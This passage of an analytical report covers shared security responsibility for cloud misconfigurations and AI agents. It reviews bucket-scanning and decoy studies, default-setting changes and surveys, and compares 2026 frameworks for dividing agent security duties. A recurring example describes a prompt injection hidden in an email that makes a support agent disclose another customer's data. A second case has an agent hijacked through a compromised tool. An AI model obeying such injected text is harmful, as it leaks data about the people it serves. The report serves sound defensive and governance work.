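| Capital One, 2019 | Firewall rule and over-broad role | Capital One. AWS could have made the metadata service safer | Capital One | Capital One. AWS added a safer metadata service as an option |
| Power Apps, 2021 | List permissions off by default | Each customer, or Microsoft for all | The customer | Customers closed their lists, then Microsoft changed the default |
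| Snowflake, 2024 | No second factor required | Each customer, or Snowflake for all | The customer | Snowflake, first for new accounts |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | No single setting. Stolen tokens gave access to customer data | Customers could limit Drift's access. The vendors could revoke its tokens | Customers for access, Salesloft for protecting the tokens it held | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |
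| Ivanti EPMM, 2023 and 2026 | None. The product had vulnerabilities | Ivanti | Ivanti to write fixes, customers to install them | Ivanti and its customers |
| Stryker, 2026 | Possibly weak limits on administrators | Stryker | Stryker | Microsoft issued advice for customers to apply |

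## Scans and decoys: how common open settings are and what new defaults changed

Researchers have searched for open cloud storage from outside to measure how often firms leave it open, and have set up decoys to see who else was searching. Datadog can see its customers' settings directly, and its yearly figures cover a period that includes several changes to default settings.

### Guessing the names of storage buckets

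Amazon's S3 service keeps files in buckets, which are top-level folders with names that are unique across all customers. There is no public list of these names, so a researcher has to guess or collect them and send a request for each one. The reply shows whether the bucket exists and, if it is open, which files it contains.

In 2018, Continella, Polino and colleagues tried almost 8.8 million possible bucket names for *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* and found 240,461 buckets. They made up most of the names from short letter combinations and altered English words, and took others from popular websites and records of internet traffic. In each open bucket, they checked up to 30 files to see whether a stranger could read them, without downloading any. They could only learn whether a stranger could add files by trying it, so they uploaded a short text that warned the owner and explained the fix.

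Anyone could list the files in 14.2% of the buckets, read at least some files in 11.4% and add files to 2.7%. These figures match the paper's table of results, but its introduction gives lower ones (11.01%, 8.46% and 2.29%) without explaining the difference.

Many of these buckets were probably open on purpose. More than half of the files in the listable buckets were .jpg pictures, and a firm with a website wants strangers to see its pictures. Letting strangers add files is much harder to justify. Continella and colleagues found 175 websites that loaded pictures or other material from buckets that anyone could write to, including the website of a national newspaper in South America. Anyone could have replaced the pictures on the newspaper's front page. The setting that exposed Alteryx's files, which admits anyone with an AWS account, appeared in 1,647 of the 13,046 buckets whose permissions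 the researchers could read.

### Why the first scan probably undercounted

Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stratosphere* that simple guessing misses the most dangerous buckets. People seem to put more sensitive files in buckets with hard-to-guess names like "invoices-prod-backup2" than in those with easy names like "abc". In their data, public buckets with sensitive files or unsafe permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard-to-guess name. When they ran the earlier guessing method again for a month, over 99% of the real buckets it guessed had names of three or four characters, while 98% of the buckets they knew from internet traffic and search engines had longer names.

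Cable and colleagues' own program, Stratosphere, guessed bucket names using techniques borrowed from password guessing. It learned from known names which words people use, such as "prod" and "test", and where they put them. With it and other sources, they found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them. They report this as 13%, but their counts work out to about 8%. Of these public buckets, 10.6% contained files whose names suggested sensitive data, such as private keys or copies of databases, which they put at 5.3 times the share in the earlier study.

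The comparison is not entirely fair to the earlier study. Continella and colleagues hadn't published all the details of their method, so Cable and colleagues had to fill some in. Names of three or four characters made up less than 4% of the buckets the original scan found by guessing, compared with 99% in the rerun. The original scan also drew more than 100,000 buckets from traffic records, which the rerun left out. But the rerun flagged about 1.3% of its public buckets as sensitive, against 3.5% for the largest collection of names from internet traffic, and Cable and colleagues used the same list of suspicious file names for both. The earlier scan therefore probably undercounted, though perhaps by less than a factor of five.

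### Whether settings were getting worse

Cable and colleagues could also read the permissions of about a quarter of the public AWS buckets. In 13% of these, a stranger could add or delete files, compared with 6% at Google. They also found 636 AWS buckets that were nominally private but let anybody change the permissions, so a stranger could have made them public. They found no such buckets at Google. They blamed AWS's complicated system, which had more than 100 separate permissions to Google's 14.

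AWS buckets updated in the past year were about four times as likely to be vulnerable as those last updated ten years earlier. Cable and colleagues concluded that the problem was getting worse. However, owners had had ten years to close or delete their worst old buckets, so the remaining ones may be safer than the whole group once was. Owners of Google buckets had also had time to do this, but those buckets showed no such pattern, which makes it somewhat more likely that AWS buckets really did become less secure.

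Telling an owner about an open bucket often had no effect. The researchers reported ten serious exposures. Six organizations replied, and five of the buckets were still open when the paper came out. A defense contractor with an official procedure for such reports never answered, while a software conference replied the same day and searched for similar mistakes. The researchers couldn't identify the owner of a bucket that exposed more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports, so AWS had to pass on the message to the travel agency responsible.

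Cable and colleagues found that other people had left warnings too, in 4,769 public buckets, nearly all of them on AWS. In 46% of these buckets, the owner kept uploading files afterwards, in one case for eight years. Under the shared responsibility model these buckets clearly belonged to the customer, but nobody there seems to have been looking at them.

### What decoys add

A scan can count open buckets but can't show whether criminals find them. To test this, Cable and colleagues set up 35 empty buckets on each of the three clouds in October 2020 and let anyone read or write to them. Strangers found some within 24 hours and had sent 563 requests by January 2021, though nobody tried to add a file. Amazon took four months to warn the researchers that their buckets were open, and the other two providers sent no warning.

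In February 2022, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues opened 112 decoy AWS buckets containing invented client lists, mail folders and keys (*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, 2023). Someone listed the files in one named "walmartdownload" within 40 minutes. Buckets with company names drew the most visitors, while those with random names that the researchers had kept secret drew almost none.

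Most visitors only checked that a bucket existed or looked at the list of files. Over the next six months, more than 700 internet addresses tried to download something, and about 100 addresses uploaded files. The first upload, after ten days, was a note on how to make the bucket private. Later uploads included a program that would have given an outsider control of any machine that ran it.

It is hard to tell from a download whether the visitor is a thief or a security researcher, so in October 2022 Izhikevich and colleagues put up 120 more decoys with the names of large companies. Each contained a document with a login for a server that supposedly belonged to a contractor. The document said the password needed three more digits. The password changed every hour, so the researchers could tell which visitor had taken it from which decoy. Visitors from 182 IP addresses downloaded the document,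 and eight of them tried to log in, more than 3,000 times in all. Three of the eight tried all 1,000 combinations of digits, and one of the other five connected from the network of a security-testing company. Only one visitor wrote to the contact address in the document to report the open bucket, and then repeatedly asked for a reward.

Decoys show how fast strangers arrive and that some of them use the passwords they find, which no count of open buckets could have shown. But decoys don't measure how many real buckets are open, and a bucket named "teslaproduction" surely attracts more visitors than one named after a wholesaler with 400 employees.

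Amazon notified Izhikevich and colleagues about only four of their 232 decoy buckets. They looked into two of these reports and found that people, not an automatic check at Amazon, had spotted the buckets. They argue that cloud providers are in the best position to warn customers, because a provider can list every public bucket and has its owner's email address. An outsider has to guess a bucket's name and then work out who owns it. This makes the provider the least-cost avoider at least for warnings, even if it can't know which buckets are open on purpose.

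### Two changes of default at AWS

A provider can also change the setting itself. In 2018, seven years after a blogger first wrote about open S3 buckets, AWS introduced a public-access block, which keeps a bucket closed even if somebody mistakenly gives strangers permission to read it. Customers had to turn it on themselves until April 2023, when AWS made it the default for new buckets.

AWS moved more gradually with its safer metadata service, which it released in 2019 after the theft from Capital One. For years new servers accepted both the old version and the safer one unless the customer turned the old one off. In late 2022 AWS added a setting to server templates that makes new servers require the safer version, and it turned this setting on in its popular Amazon Linux 2023 template. In March 2024 it added an option to require the safer version on all new servers in a region, but customers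 had to turn it on.

Datadog's yearly reports cover both changes. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) drew on more than 600 customers, and the later editions on thousands.

| Year | S3 buckets under a public-access block | AWS servers that require the safer metadata service |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | 7% |
| 2023 | 72% | 21% |
| 2024 | 79% | 32% |
| 2025 | Leveling off | About half |

After four years as an option, the public-access block covered about half of the buckets. Coverage rose 20 percentage points over the next year, according to the 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*. AWS changed the default about halfway through that year, so the new default can explain only part of the rise. Datadog also credits wider awareness of the problem.

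The block reduced exposure by much less than these figures suggest. The share of S3 buckets open to the public was 1.5% in 2023 and 1.48% in 2024, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024). Buckets had always been private unless somebody opened them, so the block mostly added a second safeguard to buckets that were already private. It may still prevent future mistakes. The change was larger on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began blocking public access on storage accounts created after November 2023, and the share of open storage containers there fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year.

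Datadog's 1.5% is far below the 14% that Continella and colleagues found, mainly because the two studies covered different buckets. Outsiders find buckets with guessable names or names that appear in internet traffic, and these are more likely to serve the public. Datadog also counts private buckets that outsiders would not find. Its customers pay for monitoring and may be more careful than most.

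### Old servers and old buckets

The metadata service is a better test of how much a default matters, because its original default was unsafe. Three years after AWS released the safer version, 93% of servers still accepted the old one, which Datadog attributed to the default.

Requiring the safer version became more common on new servers but not on old ones. In 2023, 31% of servers launched in the previous few weeks required it, compared with 13% of those more than a year old. In 2024 the figures were 42% and 10%. Firms often replace servers instead of changing them, so a safer template applies to new servers without anyone having to remember the setting. The servers still running after a year are probably those that nobody wants to change.

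Most of the old servers didn't need the old version. In 2024, 70% of all servers had used only the safer version over a two-week period, but just 32% required it. Datadog concluded that the rest of that 70% could have required it without breaking anything. Two weeks may be too short to be sure, since a program that runs once a month could still need the old version. Even so, the obstacle seems to have been inattention more than the work of changing programs, which had slowed Snowflake down.

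Tafani-Dereeper reported that the spread of public-access blocks was leveling off by 2025. This is expected of a default that applies only to new buckets. A bucket from 2016 keeps its old settings until somebody changes them, and some owners want their buckets open. Adoption of the metadata service was still growing, although Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist whom Datadog quoted in 2024, had expected it to level off soon.

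Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives no new figures for either setting, but it tracks other problems that customers have to fix themselves. Programs log in to cloud accounts with credentials called access keys, and the share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Some organizations also run ordinary servers in the account that manages all their other AWS accounts, where one break-in can expose everything. Their share rose from 9% to 14% in a year.

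These figures are the nearest thing to a comparison group, and they suggest that the two settings wouldn't have improved so quickly on their own. The comparison is weak, though, because deleting an old key may break a program that still uses it. Some voluntary measures also spread. The share of organizations whose staff reach AWS only through single sign-on rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026.

AWS changed its defaults for everyone, so there is no real control group, and customers were also reading about breaches and buying tools to check their settings at the time. Datadog sells such tools, and all its data comes from its own customers. It said in 2023 that its sample was probably better secured than average. The mix of customers also changed between editions, so a difference of two or three points between years may mean little. The gap between new and old servers is more convincing because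 it is large and appears within a single year's data, though teams that launch new servers may also be more up to date in other ways.

### Default keys in AI services

Datadog's 2026 edition applies the same method to the cloud services that firms use to access AI models. More than one in five organizations used such a service by September 2026. To call a model, a program needs either a short-lived credential or a long-lived key, which is easier to set up but keeps working for whoever steals it. Criminals use stolen keys to gain access to AI models and then resell that access.

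The three large providers have made different choices:

| AI service | Long-lived keys |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Foundry | Come with each new resource. 97% of Azure organizations leave this unchanged |
| Google's Gemini | Nearly half of the organizations that use it use such keys |
| Amazon Bedrock | 17% of the organizations that use it use such keys |

The gap between 97% and 17% is weaker evidence for the power of defaults than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The Azure figure counts organizations where the keys exist, though some may never use them, while the Amazon figure counts only organizations that do. The Google figure also shows that many firms will choose a long-lived key if it is convenient.

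Still, hardly anyone turned the Azure keys off. Microsoft had already made storage private by default in 2023, so it knew how much difference a default could make. Datadog describes long-lived keys as a "path of least resistance" that providers offer to make their AI services easier to adopt. Anderson gives a similar explanation for why vendors leave security to their users. If the metadata service is a guide, a safer default would soon reach new AI projects, but older projects could keep their keys for years unless Microsoft or the projects' owners changed them.

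A thief with this kind of key can use the AI model, but not necessarily the agent a firm has built on it. The agent's access to mail, files or payments depends on other permissions. Outside scans can find an agent's server, or a server that provides its tools, if that server responds without requiring a password. They would miss an agent that is behind a company login and has permission to read every customer record. Someone has to check those permissions from the inside, as Datadog does for cloud accounts.

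Firms may also have less time to find such mistakes. The decoys in 2022 were up for ten days before the first upload and 27 days before the first successful download. In 2026, according to Datadog, a bot using the name hackerbot-claw spent ten days probing major open-source projects for unsafe settings in the systems that build and test their code. It ran its own code in most of the projects it targeted and took over one completely. AI models have also become good at finding flaws in software. The typical cloud service in Datadog's data had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. Each gives an intruder another possible way onto a server, where they may find an old metadata service or a forgotten key.

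## Proposed divisions of duty for AI agents

Only the provider and the customer can close an open storage bucket, but an AI agent can involve five parties: the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the supplier of the software that lets the model plan and use tools, the developer who assembled the parts, and the firm that uses the agent. Between April and June 2026, two industry groups and six national cyber agencies published proposals for dividing security duties among these parties.

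To compare the proposals, suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to answer its support mailbox. A software house built the agent on a rented AI platform, using another company's model, and the agent can look up any of the wholesaler's 20,000 customer records. A stranger emails a question about a delivery and hides a line in the message telling the agent to include another customer's address and credit limit in its reply, and the agent includes them.

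### Four accountable parties for one leak

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its board approved on May 26, uses almost the same case as an example. Prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot, which then exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds four parties accountable:

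- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for injected instructions, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping its customers' processes apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for the chatbot's safeguards, for checks on its input, and for access controls that should have kept it away from the personal data.
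- The deploying organization, here the wholesaler, answers for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot may use, and having a plan for incidents.

When CoSAI (2026) announced the framework, it described the dispute it hopes to prevent, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

CoSAI sorts an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also describes eight roles, such as data provider, application developer and user. Each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do the work. For example, the developer is accountable for plugins and data connections, while the deploying organization is responsible for doing the work.

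This rule is hardest to apply to access, which matters most in the wholesaler's case. The software house, as developer, is accountable for the access controls, and the wholesaler is accountable for deciding what the agent may see. If the wholesaler asked for an agent that could read "customer records" and the software house gave it access to all 20,000, both could claim to have done their part. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI makes the deploying organization accountable for identity and access management and gives the developer only a supporting role.

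For AI systems on rented infrastructure, CoSAI's summary matrix marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". According to its key, "customer-owned" means that the customer is fully accountable, and "provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer. CoSAI presumably means that each side looks after its own part, but a firm couldn't tell from the matrix where one part ends and the other begins.

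### How the product and its autonomy change the split

Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. It generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task, so the split depends on what the customer buys.

For a finished product such as its Copilot assistant, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application, including plugins and safety systems. Microsoft and customers who build on its AI platform share responsibility for design and integration. Customers who run their own models on rented servers secure the models and applications themselves. In all three cases, Microsoft leaves user training, access and data protection to the customer.

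If the wholesaler had bought a finished support agent from Microsoft, Microsoft would have been responsible for the failed safeguards, but the wholesaler would probably still have been responsible for the access to 20,000 records. Microsoft advises firms to start with finished products because they leave firms the least to secure. The advice suits Microsoft's business, but it is also close to what the Australian Signals Directorate told small cloud customers. Microsoft also has a separate responsibility model for agents. According to CoSAI, AWS had not published a responsibility model for AI when CoSAI's framework came out.

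CoSAI also makes accountability depend on how freely an agent acts. It adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the agent does | Who is mainly accountable for its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Gives information, or takes single steps that a human starts | The user or the deploying organization |
| 2 and 3 | Carries out approved plans, or works within limits while a human watches | The application developer |
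| 4 and 5 | Works alone, with humans handling exceptions or reviewing the results later | The developer and the supplier of the agent software, jointly |

The wholesaler's agent sends replies without approval, so it is at about level 4. Joint accountability at that level is an exception to CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component. CoSAI also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers in its list of the evidence each layer should produce.

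The levels give the wholesaler an incentive to grant its agent more freedom, because it saves on wages while accountability for the agent's behavior shifts toward the suppliers. CoSAI limits this effect by keeping the wholesaler accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and for stepping in. Suppliers may also understand better than their customers how autonomous agents fail. Still, CoSAI leaves liability to law and contracts, and suppliers have little reason to accept it voluntarily. CoSAI advises customers to demand accountability clauses in their contracts for level 5 agents, but a firm with 400 employees would struggle to get them.

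The EU AI Act gives some of these duties legal force, but its main security requirements apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but one that answers questions about deliveries probably would not. The provider, which develops a high-risk system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, must make it resistant to outsiders who try to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. A firm that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

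### One party per component or one owner per agent

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes cloud security guidance, published its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*. It builds on a matrix that divides 247 control objectives, or goals for particular security measures, among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer.

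The Cloud Security Alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general and found that it did not fully cover agents, which hand work to other agents, keep memories and use other organizations' tools. The new model therefore maps the duties onto ten layers of an agent system. In a companion paper, the Alliance puts three of these layers under governance and accountability.

The Alliance's most important addition is an agent owner who can't pass accountability for the agent to anyone else. The Alliance also defines chains of accountability for agents that start other agents. In the wholesaler's case, the owner would answer for the whole leak, even if the model's weakness or the software house's code had made it possible.

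One argument for a single owner is that an agent can fail without any one part being obviously at fault. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of several agents that approve a payment together, where one plans, another retrieves information and a third acts. When the payment is wrong, the logs are scattered and nobody can tell which part caused the error. If responsibility were assigned by component, the firm would have to find the faulty component before it knew who was accountable, whereas a single owner would be accountable from the start.

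The agencies' guide also describes a support agent much like the wholesaler's. A firm connects it to another company's scheduling tool without properly checking the tool's privileges. The agent checks permissions once, at startup, and then relies on the result. An attacker who takes over the tool can therefore use the agent to manage customers' accounts, then move on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack combines a poorly checked tool, outdated permissions and poor separation between agents. The agencies consider it insufficient to analyze components one at a time. Their point is about security analysis, but the same reasoning favors making somebody accountable for the combination.

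The list of components can also change without anyone at the firm deciding to change it, so a firm that assigned each component to somebody in January could have an unassigned one by March. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, describes a team that found 14 servers supplying tools to its agents. Three had installed updates in the previous week that nobody had reviewed, and one offered a capability that had not existed when the team approved it. Pik's company sells software that tracks such changes, and the team is anonymous, so this is only an illustration.

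People outside the firm may not care which component failed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. CoSAI infers that nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. That inference supports having an agent owner more than it supports CoSAI's own rule, because the customer dealt only with the airline.

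The case for making one party responsible for each component is that an owner can't repair most of what may go wrong. The wholesaler's support manager can't retrain a model or rewrite the platform's software. CoSAI's division identifies who can make each repair. CoSAI also asks suppliers for evidence, such as the results of model providers' own test attacks and agent software suppliers' instructions for how a human can override an agent. If the owner had to bear every loss as well as answer for it, suppliers might take less care, as British banks did in Anderson's cash-machine example.

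Accountability without authority would also be unfair to the owner. Suppose the wholesaler names its support manager as owner, but only the sales director can restrict the agent's access to customer records. The support manager would be accountable for a permission they cannot change. The Alliance calls the owner an "entity", which could mean a company. If the owner is the wholesaler itself, the rule adds little to what Jansen and Grance wrote about cloud customers in 2011, and the wholesaler still has to choose a person.

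In a third view, SiliconANGLE's analysts argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. They want shared accountability for the chain's decisions and outcomes. Their analysis describes the problem well, but sharing accountability for an outcome among five companies could revive the dispute that CoSAI wants to end.

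A single owner seems the better rule inside a firm, provided that this person can refuse permissions and switch the agent off. CoSAI's own plan for implementing its framework has a similar arrangement, in which an executive sponsor is responsible for accountability and sits above five people who each lead on one layer. Between companies, CoSAI's rule is more useful, because the owner needs to know which supplier to call and what to ask for in the contract.

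### Whether agents belong to the existing security team

The US National Security Agency, one of the six agencies, announced their guide on April 30. The guide covers five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected behavior, the connections among agents and tools, and unclear accountability (NSA, 2026). It addresses its advice on design mainly to developers, on development to developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. It does not assign each risk to a single party.

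As an operator, the wholesaler should introduce the agent in stages, monitor it, and require human approval for actions that would be costly or hard to reverse. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when it needs approval. They also tell operators to clearly assign responsibility for errors.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. Agents run on software, hardware and networks, so existing rules for identity, monitoring and incident response apply to them too. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, argues that agents break the cloud's division of responsibility because the agent itself is now the actor, and that a new model is forming. SoftwareOne sells services to firms that want help with such a model. The agencies partly agree with it, though, admitting that controls designed for human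 staff don't always work for agents.

The agencies' approach would give the wholesaler's existing security team a large role. This avoids a situation where a new AI committee and the security department each expect the other to check permissions. The security team would not be the agent owner, because it doesn't know which records a support agent needs. CoSAI suggests a governance committee with members from legal, security, development, infrastructure and vendor management. In a firm with 400 employees, one person might have to fill several of those seats.

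The proposals give these answers for the leaked record:

| Proposal | Who answers for the leak | What the wholesaler still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Four parties, each for its own component | Whose mistake the broad access was, and who pays |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The agent owner, for the whole event | Whether the owner is a person, a department or the company |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Whoever the firm's own policies name | Which person or team to name |
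| Microsoft | Whoever performed the task that failed. Access is always the customer's | Which of its teams manages the agent's access |

The agencies might also object to the agent's job, since they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and reading the credit limits of 20,000 customers arguably isn't one. Firms that followed this advice strictly would have few disputes about leaked records but would give up many of the uses they buy agents for.

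### Who answers for prompt injection

The wholesaler could have limited the effects of the hidden instruction, but it couldn't have made the model immune to such instructions. Microsoft (2025) says the effects of a prompt injection range from leaking a user's data to acting with the user's credentials. The company's defenses include marking off untrusted text and using tools that detect attacks.

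Prompt injection fits the definition of a vulnerability, but no vendor has an update that eliminates it. Vendors therefore differ in how much responsibility they accept for it.

Microsoft treats the most harmful cases as vulnerabilities in its own AI systems. It rates an injection as "Critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or to take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to "Important". By this standard, the wholesaler's leak would be critical, since nobody at the firm clicked anything. Microsoft uses the ratings to decide how urgently to handle a report, and says it protects customers through timely security updates.

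That commitment covers Microsoft's products. When customers build agents with its tools, Microsoft makes them responsible for complying with relevant laws and safety standards. Jesse Liberty's *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*, a summary of Microsoft's documentation, says that developers who use its agent framework are ultimately responsible for securing data flows, including checking input and configuring tools. The same email could therefore reveal a critical vulnerability at Microsoft or a mistake by the software house, depending on who assembled the agent.

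OpenAI pays researchers who report such attacks, but through a program for problems other than conventional security vulnerabilities. To qualify, an attacker's text must, at least 50% of the time, hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who sent 100 emails could expect about ten successes.

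SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are outside the scope of Google's AI bug bounty program, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections among Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One makes a Google Home device unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of somebody's email to the attacker. Google probably excludes reports that only show a model following injected text, and pays when the result is a break-in or a theft. If so, it is close to Microsoft in judging an injection by its consequences.

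Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more weight on the customer's choices. It trains its models to recognize prompt injections, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers. But its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee". Anthropic therefore asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. It describes an agent as a model, a set of instructions and guardrails, tools, and an environment, and says that security depends on every party's choices.

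Pik takes this to mean that the model provider is responsible for the first part and the customer for the other three, but Anthropic's post doesn't assign responsibility for any of them. When a customer uses a finished Anthropic product, such as Claude Code, Anthropic supplies much more than the model, so Pik's division would give it too little responsibility. Anthropic's description fits better with Microsoft's view that, as agents gain autonomy, the most important security decisions move from the model to how developers assemble, constrain and govern the agent. Both companies sell models and benefit from this view, though it may still be correct.

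These policies show which reports a vendor will investigate, but not which losses it will cover. The vendor pays a bounty to the researcher who found the flaw, while the customer whose credit limit leaked gets nothing.

CoSAI comes closest to a detailed division of duties for injected text, but the division depends on how the text arrives. In a finished product, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for what users type and the application's developer responsible for documents that the agent retrieves. If the stranger's line arrives in a new email, it is arguably user input and so the wholesaler's responsibility, but the same line becomes the developer's responsibility if the agent finds it a week later in a stored support ticket. This division seems to depend on each party being able to inspect its own material for attacks, and hardly anyone could read every incoming email before an agent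 does.

It seems more sensible to divide the duty by what each party can change. Suppose the model provider cuts the attack's success rate from 10% to 1%. The attacker can send ten times as many emails and still expect the same number of leaked records. The software house could instead have verified the sender of each email and let the agent open only that sender's record. The injected line might still have fooled the model, but the agent could not have disclosed another customer's record.

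The wholesaler should therefore be held responsible for the leak if it could have restricted the agent's access and did not. If the product gave the agent access to every record by default, the vendor shares the blame, as with Power Apps. If the product offered no way to narrow that access, the vendor bears most of the blame.

Some agents can't work with such narrow access. An agent that looks for fraud has to compare many customers' accounts, and may also have to read messages from strangers. Better training and human approval reduce the risk, but Anthropic has found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. None of the proposals specifies who should bear the losses that remain after every party has done its share. They will probably fall first on the firm that deployed the agent, because customers know that firm. It also had the last chance to prevent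 a leak, when it decided to let the agent read strangers' messages and confidential records in the same job.

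## Surveys: who firms say is in charge

Proposals for dividing duties for AI agents leave each firm to choose its own agent owner, and several surveys in 2026 asked whom firms had chosen. Earlier surveys about cloud services, from 2018 to 2020, mostly asked whether customers understood which security duties were theirs.

### How well customers understood their cloud duties

Oracle, which sells cloud services, and the consultancy KPMG published a yearly report on cloud threats. For the 2018 report, the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group surveyed 450 people between December 2017 and January 2018. Respondents chose or managed their employer's security products, knew its cloud use well, and received an incentive to take part. Only 43% could identify the most common division of duties for IaaS (Oracle and KPMG, 2018). This question tested respondents' knowledge directly instead of asking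 how confident they were.

Oracle and KPMG (2019) asked 456 people in October and November 2018 for which types of cloud service they found the shared responsibility model "the most confusing". Respondents could choose more than one type, and 54% chose SaaS, 47% IaaS and 43% PaaS. Only 18% said they fully understood the model for every type.

This wording may exaggerate customers' confusion, since it presupposes that respondents are confused, and a manager with a single doubt about SaaS would not belong in the 18%. The order of the answers is more informative. SaaS confused the most people even though it leaves customers with the fewest duties, perhaps because short entries such as "access" cover so much work.

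Oracle and KPMG surveyed 750 people for *Demystifying the Cloud Shared Responsibility Security Model* (2020). The share who fully understood the shared responsibility model had fallen to 8%, and 67% now found SaaS confusing, yet 96% said they were very or pretty familiar with the term. The decline in understanding may be real, since firms were using more services, each with its own division of duties, but it may also reflect differences in who was surveyed.

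The 8% covered all 750 respondents, who were a mix of IT staff. But Oracle (2020) announced that it applied to "IT security executives", and Oracle and KPMG's *Mission of the Cloud-centric CISO* applied it to "cyber-leaders". The mistake misrepresented who was surveyed but made little difference to the number, which was 7% among chief information security officers (CISOs).

### Why operators make mistakes

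The best academic evidence comes from system operators, the people who change the settings. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues interviewed six operators by online chat, then surveyed 221 current and former operators in July and August 2017. They had no product to sell and did not pay participants. But they recruited mainly through mailing lists, blogs and a conference, and nearly half of the respondents worked in Germany.

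Of the 221 operators, 77% said they had misconfigured something that mattered for security. The figure rose to 89% after they saw a list of examples, which included missing updates as well as unsafe settings. One interviewee, a network engineer who had left school fairly recently, had exposed many internal hospital systems by misconfiguring a firewall. The engineer had received very little training and described the manager as the "figure it out yourself type".

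The operators also reported the causes of misconfigurations they had come across, most commonly lack of knowledge (79%), sole responsibility (77%), lack of experience (76%) and too little quality assurance (73%). The most common technical cause was the use of defaults. Lack of commitment seems a less likely explanation, since 211 of the 221 operators agreed they felt responsible for keeping their systems secure.

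The complaint about sole responsibility complicates the case for giving an agent a single owner. If one person sets the agent's permissions and nobody checks them, it is clear who is responsible, but any mistake stays in place. A firm can avoid this by making one person accountable and having a colleague review the work. TU Delft's *Simple human errors often cause cyber security breaches*, a university summary of the study, recommends both clear responsibility and a check by a second person.

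### Which department looks after agents

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports who is mainly responsible for deciding how agents log in and what they can reach, and who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. A dash means Baron gives no figure.

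| Answer | Decides on agents' access | Responsible for an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
| IT | 19% | Counted with security |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity team | 9% | – |
| Business or product owner | – | 18% |
| The user who started the action | – | 6% |
| Several teams | – | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
| Unsure | – | 15% |

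Baron concludes that no single team owns agents' access. About 77% of respondents named one department as the main owner, though the department differed between firms, and only 9% said there was no clear owner. These figures don't support the headline of Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), which claims that at most companies nobody knows.

Security and IT together decide on agents' access at 47% of the organizations but are accountable for agents' unintended actions at only 28%. Some firms therefore seem to hold one team accountable for agents whose access another team controls. But the comparison is rough because the two questions had different answer options.

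At 21% of the organizations surveyed, developers or engineers decide what AI agents can access. The survey didn't compare these organizations with the others, so it can't show whether developers with a launch date to meet give agents unnecessary access.

Agents can lack an owner even when a department is in charge of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (April 2026) reports a survey of 445 IT and security professionals. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for it. Only 15% of organizations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, given by 34%, was that 26% to 50% of their agents had one.

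These results can fit with Baron's. A firm might put its security department in charge of agents' access in general and still have an AI sales agent that nobody took over when its creator left. The firm may not even know the agent exists. In another survey from the same month, the Cloud Security Alliance found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises.

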